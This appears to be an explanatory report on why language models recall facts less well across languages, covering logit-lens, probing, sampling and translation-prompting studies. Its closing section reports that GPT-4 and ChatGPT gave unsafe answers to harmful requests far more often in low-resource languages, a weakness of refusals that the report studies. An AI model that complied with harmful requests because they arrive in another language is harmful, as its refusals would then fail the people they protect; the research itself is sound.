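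These scores are much lower than GPT-5's on ECLeKTic, where it transfers about four-fifths of the facts it knows. One reason is that the two scores measure different things. At a rate of 5.9%, a thousand English documents about a fact would help as much as about 59 Arabic ones, and since the first few dozen documents help most, that may be enough for a model to learn the fact. Ten English documents about an obscure fact would help less than a single Arabic one. The experimental models were also much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers kept translations of the English documents out of the Arabic half. Ordinary web text includes many translated pages, which may help a model connect two languages. The experiments show that separate storage can arise in training, but not how much of it remains in GPT-5.

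### Does the answer get lost in the last layers?

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, and a final step converts this state into a probability for every possible next token. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply that final step to the state halfway up the stack and see which words would be most probable if the model stopped there.

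In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used it on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and a small version of BLOOM. They asked the models about 2,619 facts, such as the capital of Canada, and recorded how highly each layer ranked the right answer in English and in the language of the question.

In Llama 2, the correct answer in English and its equivalent in the target language both started to rise as candidates around layer 12 of 32. Around layer 28, the English word began to fall while the target-language word kept rising. The model's internal states for the same question in different languages were most similar in the middle layers, a shared stage that Wang and colleagues call a concept space. The strongest candidates in these layers were mostly English words in Llama 2, but came from several European languages in BLOOM.

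They compared questions about the same fact with questions of the same type about different things, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, to see what the shared stage contained. Up to about layer 12, Llama 2's states were almost as similar for different capitals as for the same one. After that, the states stayed similar only for questions about the same fact. The model seems to identify the type of fact requested, then find the answer, and then switch to the language of the reply.

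The errors often came in that last step. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 ranked "Ottawa" first in its middle layers but answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. On average across all the questions it got wrong, the right answer similarly rose in the middle layers before a wrong one overtook it near the end.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by skipping the last layers. For each language they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

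final state ≈ W × (state at an earlier layer) + b

They estimated W and b from questions the model had answered correctly, 25 for each type of fact. For any other question, they applied this formula to the state at layer 30 of Llama 2, or layer 21 of BLOOM, in place of the remaining layers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. When they instead trained the models further on a similar number of examples, Llama 2 reached only 72.3% and BLOOM fell to 31.7%.

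The repair removed only about 15% of the errors in each model, possibly because a straight-line formula is too crude or because most of the errors happen earlier.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found evidence for earlier errors in Llama 3.2 3B. The correct English word had ranked first in the middle layers in only 21.7% of the cases where the model answered wrongly, so late errors explain roughly a fifth of its failures. In the rest, the model never reached the English answer.

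The model still stored some of the facts it failed to recall. Lu and colleagues gave it five worked examples before each question, averaged the resulting internal states, and added this average to the state at layer 3 when the model answered without examples. The right English word then appeared in the middle layers more often, although the model had received no new facts. A similar adjustment at layer 21 raised the share of English answers that the model converted correctly, from 39.6% to 67.7%. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by 19 points on average.

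*PolyFact* (2026) describes the same late failure in Spanish, where a model internally ranked "London" highly but didn't produce "Londres". Training that rewarded the model for consistency between languages fixed this example and a similar one in Chinese.

All of these studies used fairly small open models that answered without writing out any reasoning first. The questions tended to ask for well-known facts, such as capitals, currencies and religions. Training text in most major languages states that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, so when Llama 2 retrieves "Ottawa" for a Chinese question, it may be using something it learned from Chinese text. The shared middle layers don't show that it could also answer a Chinese question using a fact that appeared only in its English training text.

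### Encoded in the model but missing from the answer

*Fair Fact-Checking* estimates how much of the gap consists of knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, though only for the task of judging whether a claim is true. Eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, judged 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. The score is the probability that a model rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

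The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether the claim is true. If the probe is correct when the model's answer is wrong, the model has encoded the relevant information but not used it.

| | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Loss between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

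Outside English, the models encode the truth a little less clearly, which accounts for 0.026 of the English advantage of 0.046, and they make poorer use of what they encode, which accounts for 0.021. (The differences come from unrounded figures.) Llama 3B in Arabic is the extreme case, where the verdicts scored 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.871.

The researchers could repair most of the second part with a rotation. As a simplified picture, each claim is a point on a map. In English, true claims lie to the east and false claims to the west, and the model's final step measures only how far east a claim is. In Arabic, true claims lie to the north and false claims to the south. The two groups are as far apart as they are in English, but the final step can't separate them until the map is rotated by 90 degrees.

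The researchers used half of the claims to calculate such a rotation for each language, along with a shift to line up the centres, and tested the result on the other half. The correction closed 75% of the gap on average and raised Llama 3B's Arabic score to 0.841. Rotating and shifting points doesn't change the distances between them, so the improvement had to come from information the model had already encoded. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of Arabic and English claims before calculating the rotation, the models did much worse than with no correction.

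The averages mostly reflect two weak models, Llama 3B and Mistral 7B, whose gaps of 0.116 and 0.130 make up two-thirds of the total. The five largest models had gaps of 0.006 to 0.027. Judging a claim is also easier than producing the answer. A model might correctly judge that Meister is Pitt's German voice but be unable to name him, so the split between encoded and unencoded knowledge could be quite different on ECLeKTic.

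### The right answer, but less firmly

Recall failures are common even within one language. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to facts that the model had stored but could not recall. Piratla and colleagues argue that recall failures also account for most of the gap between languages. In their view, a model favours the same answer in both languages but less strongly in the target language, so its replies there vary more.

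One example from Piratla and colleagues, drawn from a Hindi Wikipedia article, asks when the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but often got it wrong in Hebrew. When the researchers collected a hundred answers, the years given in the target languages were spread around 1992. In one set of samples they averaged 1991.7, give or take 8.4 years. If the model could not reach the fact from another language, its guesses should have been scattered widely instead of clustering around the right year.

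#### The mixture model

Piratla and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Each possible answer i has a score z_i, and in the source language the model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

e^(α_s × z_i)

The number α_s controls how much more likely the model is to give its top answer than any other. When α_s is large, the model nearly always gives that answer, and when α_s is close to zero, all answers are about equally likely.

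In the target language, the scores stay the same for a share π of questions, but a smaller number, α_t, replaces α_s. The same answer still scores highest, but the model gives it less often. For the remaining questions, the scores are different and another answer scores highest. Piratla and colleagues call the first kind of error unbiased and the second biased.

Repeating a question affects the two kinds differently. If the model's most likely answer is the same in both languages, taking the most common of many answers in each makes the two languages agree more. If the most likely answers differ, it makes them agree less, because each language converges on a different answer. Piratla and colleagues prove both results in their first two propositions.

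Their third proposition gives the lowest confidence that a model can have in the target language when the favourite is the same. Confidence here means the probability of giving the favourite answer. With source confidence p, m possible answers and a relative scale γ = α_t ÷ α_s,

target confidence ≥ 1 ÷ [1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^γ]

Take ten possible answers and a relative scale of 0.5. If the model has a confidence of 0.9 in the source language:

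- (m − 1)^(1−γ) = 9^0.5 = 3
- ((1 − p) ÷ p)^γ = (0.1 ÷ 0.9)^0.5 = 1/3
- target confidence ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × 1/3) = 0.5

A model that gives its most frequent answer nine times out of ten in Hindi may give it only half the time in Hebrew. With a source confidence of 0.99, the second factor is about 0.1 and the guaranteed confidence is 1 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.77. Confidence drops much less between languages for facts that the model recalls firmly.

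In the worst case, the nine other answers are equally likely. At a source confidence of 0.9, each of them has a probability of about 0.011, so the top answer is 81 times as likely as any one of them. A relative scale of 0.5 reduces this ratio to its square root, 9, which lowers the top answer's probability to 0.5 and raises each of the others to about 0.056.

A vote recovers the favourite answer because it is still much more likely than any other. In this example, a single reply in the target language matches the favourite half the time, and the remaining replies are spread over nine different answers. The most common of ten replies therefore matches the favourite about 93% of the time, with ties broken at random, and more replies would bring that closer to 100%. Voting only helps if the favourite is right. If a model consistently gives a false answer in Hindi, voting in Hebrew will recover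 the same false answer.

#### The repeated-sampling test

To find out which kind of error dominates, Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, every question ten times in each language. Since ECLeKTic answers are free text, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists for each language, and compared the source and target averages.

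The averages moved closer together as the number of replies grew from one to ten. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, they ended up as close as the averages of correct answers, which never match exactly across languages because the wording differs. For the mixed-language version of MMLU, the estimate was 95%.

Questions whose answer is a year give a cleaner test. With ten replies per question, three of the four models shown no longer had a statistically significant difference in accuracy between source and target languages. Answers in the two languages also matched more often on questions where the model had higher confidence in the source language, as the third proposition predicts.

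Some of the remaining 5 to 10% may come from faulty translations. In one question, the translation changed a festival's name from "Rock Basement" to "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once given the right name.

The 90% figure, however, is a share of all questions, including those the model can't answer in any language. GPT-5 gets about a third of ECLeKTic questions wrong even in the source language. If it guesses similar years in Hindi and Hebrew for an unfamiliar organisation, the averages will also be close, and the question will count towards the 90%. The share could be lower among the questions that matter for the gap, which are those the model gets right in the source language and wrong in the target language. The results for years are better evidence because they show the difference in accuracy shrinking.

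Another finding fits the mixture model less well. Developers can turn down the randomness of a language model's replies, and with no randomness the model should always give its most likely answer. Under that setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered that Kreeda Bharti dates from 1986. Piratla and colleagues suspect that the setting also changes the text the model writes before its answer, which leads it to a different answer. If so, a model's most likely answer is less fixed than the equations assume.

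### Trouble with names

Piratla and colleagues don't know why models are less certain in the target language, but names seem to be a large part of the reason. They took ECLeKTic questions in the target language and put the names of people, places and organisations back into their original form, so a Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti would contain the name in Hindi script. This change alone recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost, and the remaining difference from the source language was not statistically significant.

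Part of this improvement could occur because a name in Hindi script also reveals that the fact comes from Hindi sources. Goldman and colleagues found that just telling Gemini 2.0 Flash the source language raised its overall success by seven points.

*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found a smaller effect in other models. The test inserted opening words containing the original name at the start of a model's thinking, and compared the results with those from the same words without the name. Across three open models, including the name raised ECLeKTic accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the question was in a different script from the source language, and by 0.5 points when the script was the same. This closed 13% to 38% of the accuracy gap between the two groups, depending on the model.

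The two results are hard to compare directly because they come from different models and the name appears in a different place in each. Both still suggest that names are a weak spot, but the figure of 60 to 70% may not hold beyond the Gemini 2.0 models.

Bandarkar and colleagues also estimated the effect of script while controlling for how well each model reads the target language. A script shared by the source and target languages raised the chance of a right answer by 12 points on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo. After accounting for script and reading ability, they found no significant effect of the two languages being related, or even being the same. For a model that reads German and Indonesian equally well, a German fact is therefore about as easy to recall in Indonesian as in German.

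Names are often ambiguous when written in another script. For example, a Hebrew spelling of an Indian name may correspond to several originals. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about which original name a question might refer to. The models improved slightly, mostly on questions in a different script. They had learned no new facts, so they must have already stored some that they were failing to retrieve.

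A more direct test is to have a model translate the names, as *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) does for the subject and answer of each fact. According to *Fair Fact-Checking*, that study links consistent answers to success at matching names, and finds that models are more consistent when the prompt gives the subject's name in English.

Name matching might also explain part of the Persian experiment, though restoring the spelling of names didn't help. Removing every sentence about Einstein from the Persian text also removed the Persian spelling of "Einstein", so the model may have stored the English facts but failed to recognise whom the question was about. Putting the names back in neutral sentences lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 28.0%, so a model apparently needs to see a name used in informative text.

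### How far the explanations fit together

A model can't store a fact completely separately in each language and also favour the same answer across languages. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had learned about Kreeda Bharti only in Hindi and kept that knowledge separate, its Hebrew answers would not be spread around 1992. Gaber and colleagues' results with invented facts were almost exactly what separate storage predicts. But their models were far smaller, and the value of a document in the other language rose from 0.9% to 5.9% when they went from 360 million to 7 billion weights. Models as large as Gemini may share much more, but nobody has run the invented-fact experiment on one.

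Edits that fail to carry over to other languages also seem to contradict the idea of a shared concept space. If Llama 2 finds answers in middle layers that all languages use, a change to those layers should affect every language. One possible explanation is that languages represent the answer in the same way but use different weights to reach it. An edit might then change the weights that lead from an English question to "Ottawa" but not those that lead there from a Chinese one.

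Weak recall, by contrast, is compatible with most of the other findings. The mixture model describes a pattern in a model's answers without explaining its cause. A model trained on a fact many times in Hindi and a few times in Hebrew could hold two separate copies, one strong and one weak, and its Hebrew answers would vary around the right one, as Piratla and colleagues observed. A name that the model only partly recognises would have the same effect. Errors in the last layers would too, if the model answered "Ottawa" on most attempts and "Toronto" on some. If it answered "Toronto" nearly every time, the error would be a bias, and voting wouldn't remove it. Wang and colleagues didn't report repeated answers, so it is unclear which of these happens in Llama 2.

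Models also differ in which language they do better in, which makes a single cause less likely. On regional questions, Romanou and colleagues found that all four leading commercial models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while eighteen of the twenty open models did better in English, by up to 11 points. An open model that reads Greek poorly may gain more from reading the question in English than it loses from having learned the relevant facts in Greek.

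Finally, the variance result covers only languages with plenty of training text. Piratla and colleagues tested the twelve languages of ECLeKTic and five European ones, and say that their analysis may not apply to languages poorly represented in training. They did check some languages they class as low-resource, but for one of their main tests these were Hebrew and Indonesian, which have far more text online than Zulu or Javanese. Adding translations of the question to the prompt helped on average, but even for facts transferred between Hebrew and Indonesian, it lowered the scores of four of the six models. In a language with little training text, a model may fail to recognise the name or interpret the question. Its answers would then not centre on the right one, and asking repeatedly would only produce more guesses.

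## How much more does a model reveal when other languages are used?

Using other languages brings out facts that a model fails to give when asked directly. In the most detailed test so far, accuracy rose by about 15 points when the model could choose which language to work in. Part of that gain probably comes from the extra reasoning rather than the change of language. For questions in English, just making thirteen attempts in English produces nearly as many right answers as making one attempt in each of thirteen languages. Other languages add much more when the question is in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew or Arabic.

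### Telling a model where a fact comes from

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the ECLeKTic questions with increasing amounts of help.

| Help in the prompt | Overall success | Transfer rate | Implied source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 62.3% | 55% |
| A reminder that it may use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% | 55% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% | 59% |
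| The language and the title of the Wikipedia article | 47.4% | 75.8% | 63% |
| The source text itself | 94.3% | 96.0% | 98% |

The general reminder made no significant difference. Naming the language raised overall success by seven points, and adding the article's title raised it by another six. The title was in its original language, so it often showed the model how to spell the name in question, and spelling names is a known weakness.

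The last column is overall success divided by the transfer rate. It suggests that naming the language did more than improve transfer between languages. Accuracy in the source language also rose by about four points, even though a question in German about a German fact already shows which language to draw on. Better transfer accounts for roughly two-thirds of the seven-point gain. The rest could be chance, since the margins of error are one to two points, or the extra sentence may help for reasons unrelated to language.

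This kind of hint only works if somebody already knows where the fact comes from. The other methods don't require that.

### Adding translations to the question

Piratla and colleagues gave the model a question in the target language, followed by one, three or five translations of it, and asked for an answer in the target language. They left out translations in the script of the source language. For example, when they asked about a German fact in Hindi, they did not include an English or Spanish version, which would have shown the German spelling of the names.

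They also tried having the model translate the question into English before answering. The table shows overall success on ECLeKTic.

| Model | Question alone | Through English | One translation | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 51.9 | 50.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 31.7 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
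| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 30.8 | 35.8 | 35.7 |

Using five translations raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 5.1 points for the Gemini and GPT models and by 12 points for DeepSeek-R1. Going through English helped DeepSeek-R1 just as much but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower with three translations than with none, but four points higher with five, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

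Piratla and colleagues take these gains as further evidence that weak recall causes much of the cross-lingual gap. But the translations came from ECLeKTic, and human annotators had checked them. Ordinary users would have to rely on the model's own translations, including its guesses about how to spell a name.

### Letting the model choose a language

Diskind and colleagues (June 2026) had the model do the translating. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast on ECLeKTic and CLIKE, which together cover 17 languages. CLIKE is the collection of facts in 13 languages that Ifergan and colleagues used for their editing experiments, and they used a sample of about 18,000 of its questions. CLIKE's facts also appear in the Wikipedia of the question's language, so a model could have learned them there directly.

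The instructions were always in the same language as the question. For example, a Japanese question came with Japanese instructions to translate it into English, answer it in English, and translate the answer back. The most elaborate prompt contained a warning that the fact might not be available in English or another popular language, followed by instructions to work out where the fact probably came from, choose a suitable language, translate the question, reason step by step in that language, and translate the answer back.

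| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Think in the question's language, then answer | 62.1% | 44.6% |
| Translate into English and answer there | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| Translate into the source language, which the prompt names | not tested | 51.0% |
| Work out the fact's origin and choose a language | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| Thirteen attempts in the question's language, then pick one answer | 64.0% | 50.6% |
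| One attempt in each language, then pick one answer | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| Thirteen attempts with a chosen language, then pick one answer | 75.0% | 59.3% |

(The last three rows use whichever way of picking an answer worked best.)

These figures probably describe a single model. The tables they come from don't name one, but the standard errors are about the size expected if one model answered each question once. Pooling answers from six models would make the errors less than half as large. A separate chart shows that using other languages improved ECLeKTic accuracy for all six models, but the exact gains in the table may not hold for each of them.

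#### Is it the language or the reasoning?

Diskind and colleagues found that choosing a language to think in raised accuracy by about 16 points on CLIKE and 15 on ECLeKTic. Writing out reasoning can help by itself, so they compared this with thinking in the question's own language, which raised accuracy by 7.5 and 6 points. Going through English raised it by about 12 and 9. They conclude that the change of language is the main reason for the improvement.

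The two prompts differ in more than language, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of language. One only tells the model to think about the question first, while the other also tells it to consider where the fact comes from and to reason step by step. A fairer control would give the model all of these instructions but have it reason in the question's language.

Other results suggest that asking about the fact's origin matters. Letting the model choose a language worked slightly better than telling it the right one (53.1% against 51.0%), which is odd if the benefit comes only from using the right language. When the prompt let the model choose a language but didn't ask about the fact's origin, accuracy on ECLeKTic was only about 50%. On CLIKE, where the facts are less local, leaving out the question about origin made no difference.

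The gain also depends on the language of the question. On CLIKE, accuracy on English questions rose from 66.5% to 72.6% with thinking in English and to 75.5% with a chosen language. For Japanese questions, it rose from 39.3% to 52.6% with thinking in Japanese and to 66.8% with a chosen language. Translating the Japanese questions into English did just as well, at 67.2%.

English is often a good choice. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but that translating into English sometimes introduces errors. In one such error, reported by Diskind and colleagues, a model was asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. When it translated the question into English, it spelled the name "Prikon" and found nothing. When it chose Spanish, it spelled the name correctly and identified the company, Promotora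 de Construcciones, S.A. (PRECONSA).

Another example was a question in Italian about where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his degree. In English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires, a natural guess for an Argentine lawyer. In Spanish, it correctly answered the National University of La Plata. Diskind and colleagues picked these examples from cases where English had failed and the chosen language had succeeded, so the examples don't show how often this happens. The model might also have answered La Plata on a second attempt in English.

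#### More consistent answers

Using other languages also made answers more consistent across languages. On CLIKE, consistency was 49.8% when the model answered directly, 70.8% when it chose a language, and 74.1% when it tried once in each language and picked an answer.

Most of this rise in consistency follows from higher accuracy, since two right answers to the same question nearly always agree. Diskind and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They then calculated how consistent the answers would have been if the sizes of these groups had changed but the rate of agreement within each had not. The result was 66.4% for the chosen language and 68.1% for one attempt in each language. Actual consistency was 4 to 6 points higher, a difference that accuracy doesn't explain. This may be because a Hebrew and a Russian question are more likely to end in the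 same answer, even a wrong one, when both go through English.

### Finding the right answer among many

When the model answered once in each language, at least one answer was right for 86.3% of CLIKE questions and 79.3% of ECLeKTic questions. These scores are the highest the method could achieve. When the model then picked one of these answers, its accuracy was 72.3% on CLIKE and 54.0% on ECLeKTic. For about a quarter of ECLeKTic questions, the model produced the right answer but did not pick it.

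The ceiling is easy to calculate because the judge has the correct answers, but the model has to choose among its answers without them. Suppose it is asked the question about Stiglitz in twelve languages. It gives the correct answer, La Plata, in Spanish and Portuguese, Buenos Aires in seven other languages, and three different universities in the rest. This counts as a success under the any-language score, but a majority vote picks Buenos Aires. A majority vote will usually miss a local fact if the model recalls it in only a few languages and gives the same plausible guess in all the others.

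Diskind and colleagues tried to correct for this by telling the model that the majority might be wrong and that some languages might be better sources for the question. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic only from 53.4% to 54.0% and made no real difference on CLIKE.

Using more languages doesn't necessarily improve the final answer. In another version, the model first predicted which three languages would be most useful and made one attempt in each. At least one answer was right for 64.5% of ECLeKTic questions, 15 percentage points less than with all the languages, but the final accuracy was about the same, at 54.8%. The additional languages produced more right answers and also more wrong ones to choose from.

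Combining languages within a single response didn't help either. When the model had to answer in English and in one other language before giving a final answer, it kept its first answer in 99% of cases. It seems to have translated the answer it had already written.

### How extra attempts inflate a score

An any-language score rises with the number of attempts even if language makes no difference. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

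1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With thirteen attempts, it is 94.5%. The calculation is the same whether the attempts are in different languages or all in English.

Real attempts aren't independent in this way. The model in the table was right 54.6% of the time on CLIKE when answering directly. If its attempts were independent, thirteen of them would almost always include a right answer, but thirteen attempts in the question's language included a right answer for only 76.1% of questions. The model gets some questions right nearly every time and others almost never, and the inflation comes from the questions in between.

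Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 50 right, has a 20% chance on another 25 and never gets the remaining 25 right. Its expected score is:

- 55% with one attempt (50 + 25 × 0.20)
- 67% with five attempts (50 + 25 × 0.67)
- 74% with thirteen attempts (50 + 25 × 0.945)

Those extra successes are better evidence of knowledge when the question is hard to guess. If a question has five plausible answers, being right a fifth of the time is no better than chance. But a model that picks the right university out of hundreds a fifth of the time must have stored something about the fact, even if it can't recall it reliably.

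### The same number of attempts in one language

One can measure what the languages themselves add by comparing one attempt in each of thirteen languages with thirteen attempts in the question's language. Diskind and colleagues report both results for CLIKE, apparently again for a single model. The middle two columns show how often at least one attempt was right.

| Language of the question | One direct answer | Thirteen attempts in that language | One attempt in each of 13 languages | Added by other languages |
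|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 3.2 |
| Spanish | 66.5% | 84.2% | 87.9% | 3.7 |
| French | 64.4% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 4.2 |
| Russian | 50.2% | 72.3% | 85.1% | 12.8 |
| Chinese | 37.3% | 63.6% | 80.1% | 16.5 |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 66.9% | 83.7% | 16.8 |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 68.5% | 86.2% | 17.7 |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 70.6% | 88.5% | 17.9 |
| All 13 languages | 54.6% | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.2 |

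For English questions, the any-language score is 20.7 points higher than the score for one direct answer. Repeated attempts in English account for 17.5 of those points, and other languages add the remaining 3.2, or about 15% of the gain. For Chinese questions, other languages add 16.5 of the 42.8 points gained, or 39%.

Thirteen attempts in English therefore give an English speaker at least one right answer on 84.0% of questions, while a Chinese speaker gets one on only 80.1%, even with all thirteen languages. The sets of questions aren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that for widely known facts, other languages help mainly by letting the model avoid a language in which it recalls poorly. Diskind and colleagues don't report how often thirteen attempts in English alone produce a right answer to a Chinese question, which would be useful to know.

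Other languages should matter more on ECLeKTic, because most of its facts are scarce in English. For English questions, thirteen attempts in English included a right answer 75.0% of the time, compared with 78.6% for one attempt in each language, a difference within the margin of error. When the model considered the fact's origin and then chose which languages to use for the thirteen attempts, the figure was 83.9%. This is about nine points higher than with English alone, though some of the gain may come from thinking about the origin rather than from using other languages.

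The comparison has two weaknesses. Thirteen identical prompts probably produce less varied answers than thirteen different ones, so rewording the question thirteen ways in English might have closed more of the gap. It is also unclear whether the model thought before answering in its thirteen attempts in the question's language. The tables label these attempts as if it did, but the prompt listed for them asks for a direct answer. If the model did think first, these attempts had an advantage over the ones in other languages, which involved only translating and answering. If it didn't, thinking might have produced even more right answers in English.

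When the model has picked a single answer, using several languages still gives higher accuracy overall than repeated attempts in the question's language. On CLIKE, accuracy was 64.0% with thirteen attempts in the question's language and 72.3% with one attempt in each language. Diskind and colleagues also found that, for the same number of tokens, using other languages gave better results than doing more work in the original language. For English questions on ECLeKTic, however, thirteen attempts in English gave 53.9% accuracy, compared with 50.8% for one attempt in each language.

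### Hidden knowledge in one language

Research in English alone also shows that models hold more facts than they state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for this hidden knowledge in three open models with about 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels.

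They measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers:

knowledge of a fact = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The possible answers include two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma gives "BMW" the highest probability by a wide margin. The right answer is more probable than the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, so the score is 3/8.

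Gekhman and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. They call knowledge hidden when the internal state ranks answers better than anything observable from outside, including the model's own assessment of each answer. The internal score was higher than the best external one by 40% on average across the three models, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

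They then had each model answer every question 1,000 times. A randomly chosen answer was right 13.3% of the time, and at least one of the thousand was right for 44.3% of questions. The most common answer was right for only 22.0% of questions, and the answer chosen by the probe was right for 23.7%. Diskind and colleagues found the same difficulty in selecting the right answer across languages, but this experiment used only one language. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses that the model could not have identified as correct.

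Some knowledge also stays hidden after repeated attempts. For 9% of questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. They didn't test other languages, so we don't know whether the model would have given these answers if asked in another language.

### What thinking adds without changing language

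Thinking can help models recall some facts that they don't recall through repeated attempts alone. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 2,000 factual questions up to 100 times in each mode. For the same number of attempts, the models got at least one answer right more often with thinking on, and this advantage often grew with more attempts. In one test, thinking nearly doubled Qwen's score.

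Most of the questions didn't need to be broken into steps, and the few complex ones didn't benefit more from thinking. To see why thinking helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for normal thinking. Producing more text apparently gives the model more computation before it answers, although filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

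Recalling related facts also helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when it was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and answered immediately. While thinking, it listed the kings in order and got it right. The researchers removed the answer from that list and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off, and it still named the right king. Meaningless text of similar length didn't have this effect.

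The benefit depends on getting the related facts right. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because models make more mistakes on harder questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Both effects could contribute to Diskind and colleagues' results. Translating a question and its answer produces more text, and when the model works out that Stiglitz was Argentine, it adds a related fact before writing any Spanish. They also switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking to examine its written reasoning. The 15-point gain is therefore relative to a model answering with little or no thought, and it might be smaller for one that thinks by default.

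Default thinking is also an imperfect baseline. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason and found that they reason best on factual questions only when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. Training that rewards right answers to factual questions improved their recall. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps most with obscure facts, which the leading models store almost as often as popular ones but recall much less often. ECLeKTic consists largely of facts that are obscure in most languages, so a model could recall some of them by thinking better, without a change of language.

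Translation experiments by Piratla and colleagues give a rough idea of what other languages add for models that already think before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently run with thinking on, gained five points from five translations and less than two from going through English. DeepSeek-R1, which also thinks, gained about 12 points from either method, so thinking does not make other languages redundant for every model.

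## Do refusals hold in languages other than English?

In 2023, refusals depended on language. OpenAI's GPT-4 was about ten times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese as in English, and in one test it answered more than half of the harmful requests in Zulu. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the gap had nearly disappeared in the languages Anthropic tested, though all of these have plenty of text online. Small open models tested in Somali in May 2026 still refused far less often than in English, mostly because they could not write a sensible reply.

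### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in nine languages

Deng and colleagues studied what happens when users ask for something harmful in their own language without trying to trick the model. They collected 315 harmful requests in English, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a dataset Anthropic built for safety testing. Native speakers translated the requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations.

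The researchers gave every version of each request to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to GPT-4. They translated the replies into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label each one as safe, unsafe or invalid. A safe reply could be a refusal or anything else without harmful content. In a smaller trial, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

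The table shows the share of requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Language of the request | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| Average of the nine languages | 10.19% | 5.96% |
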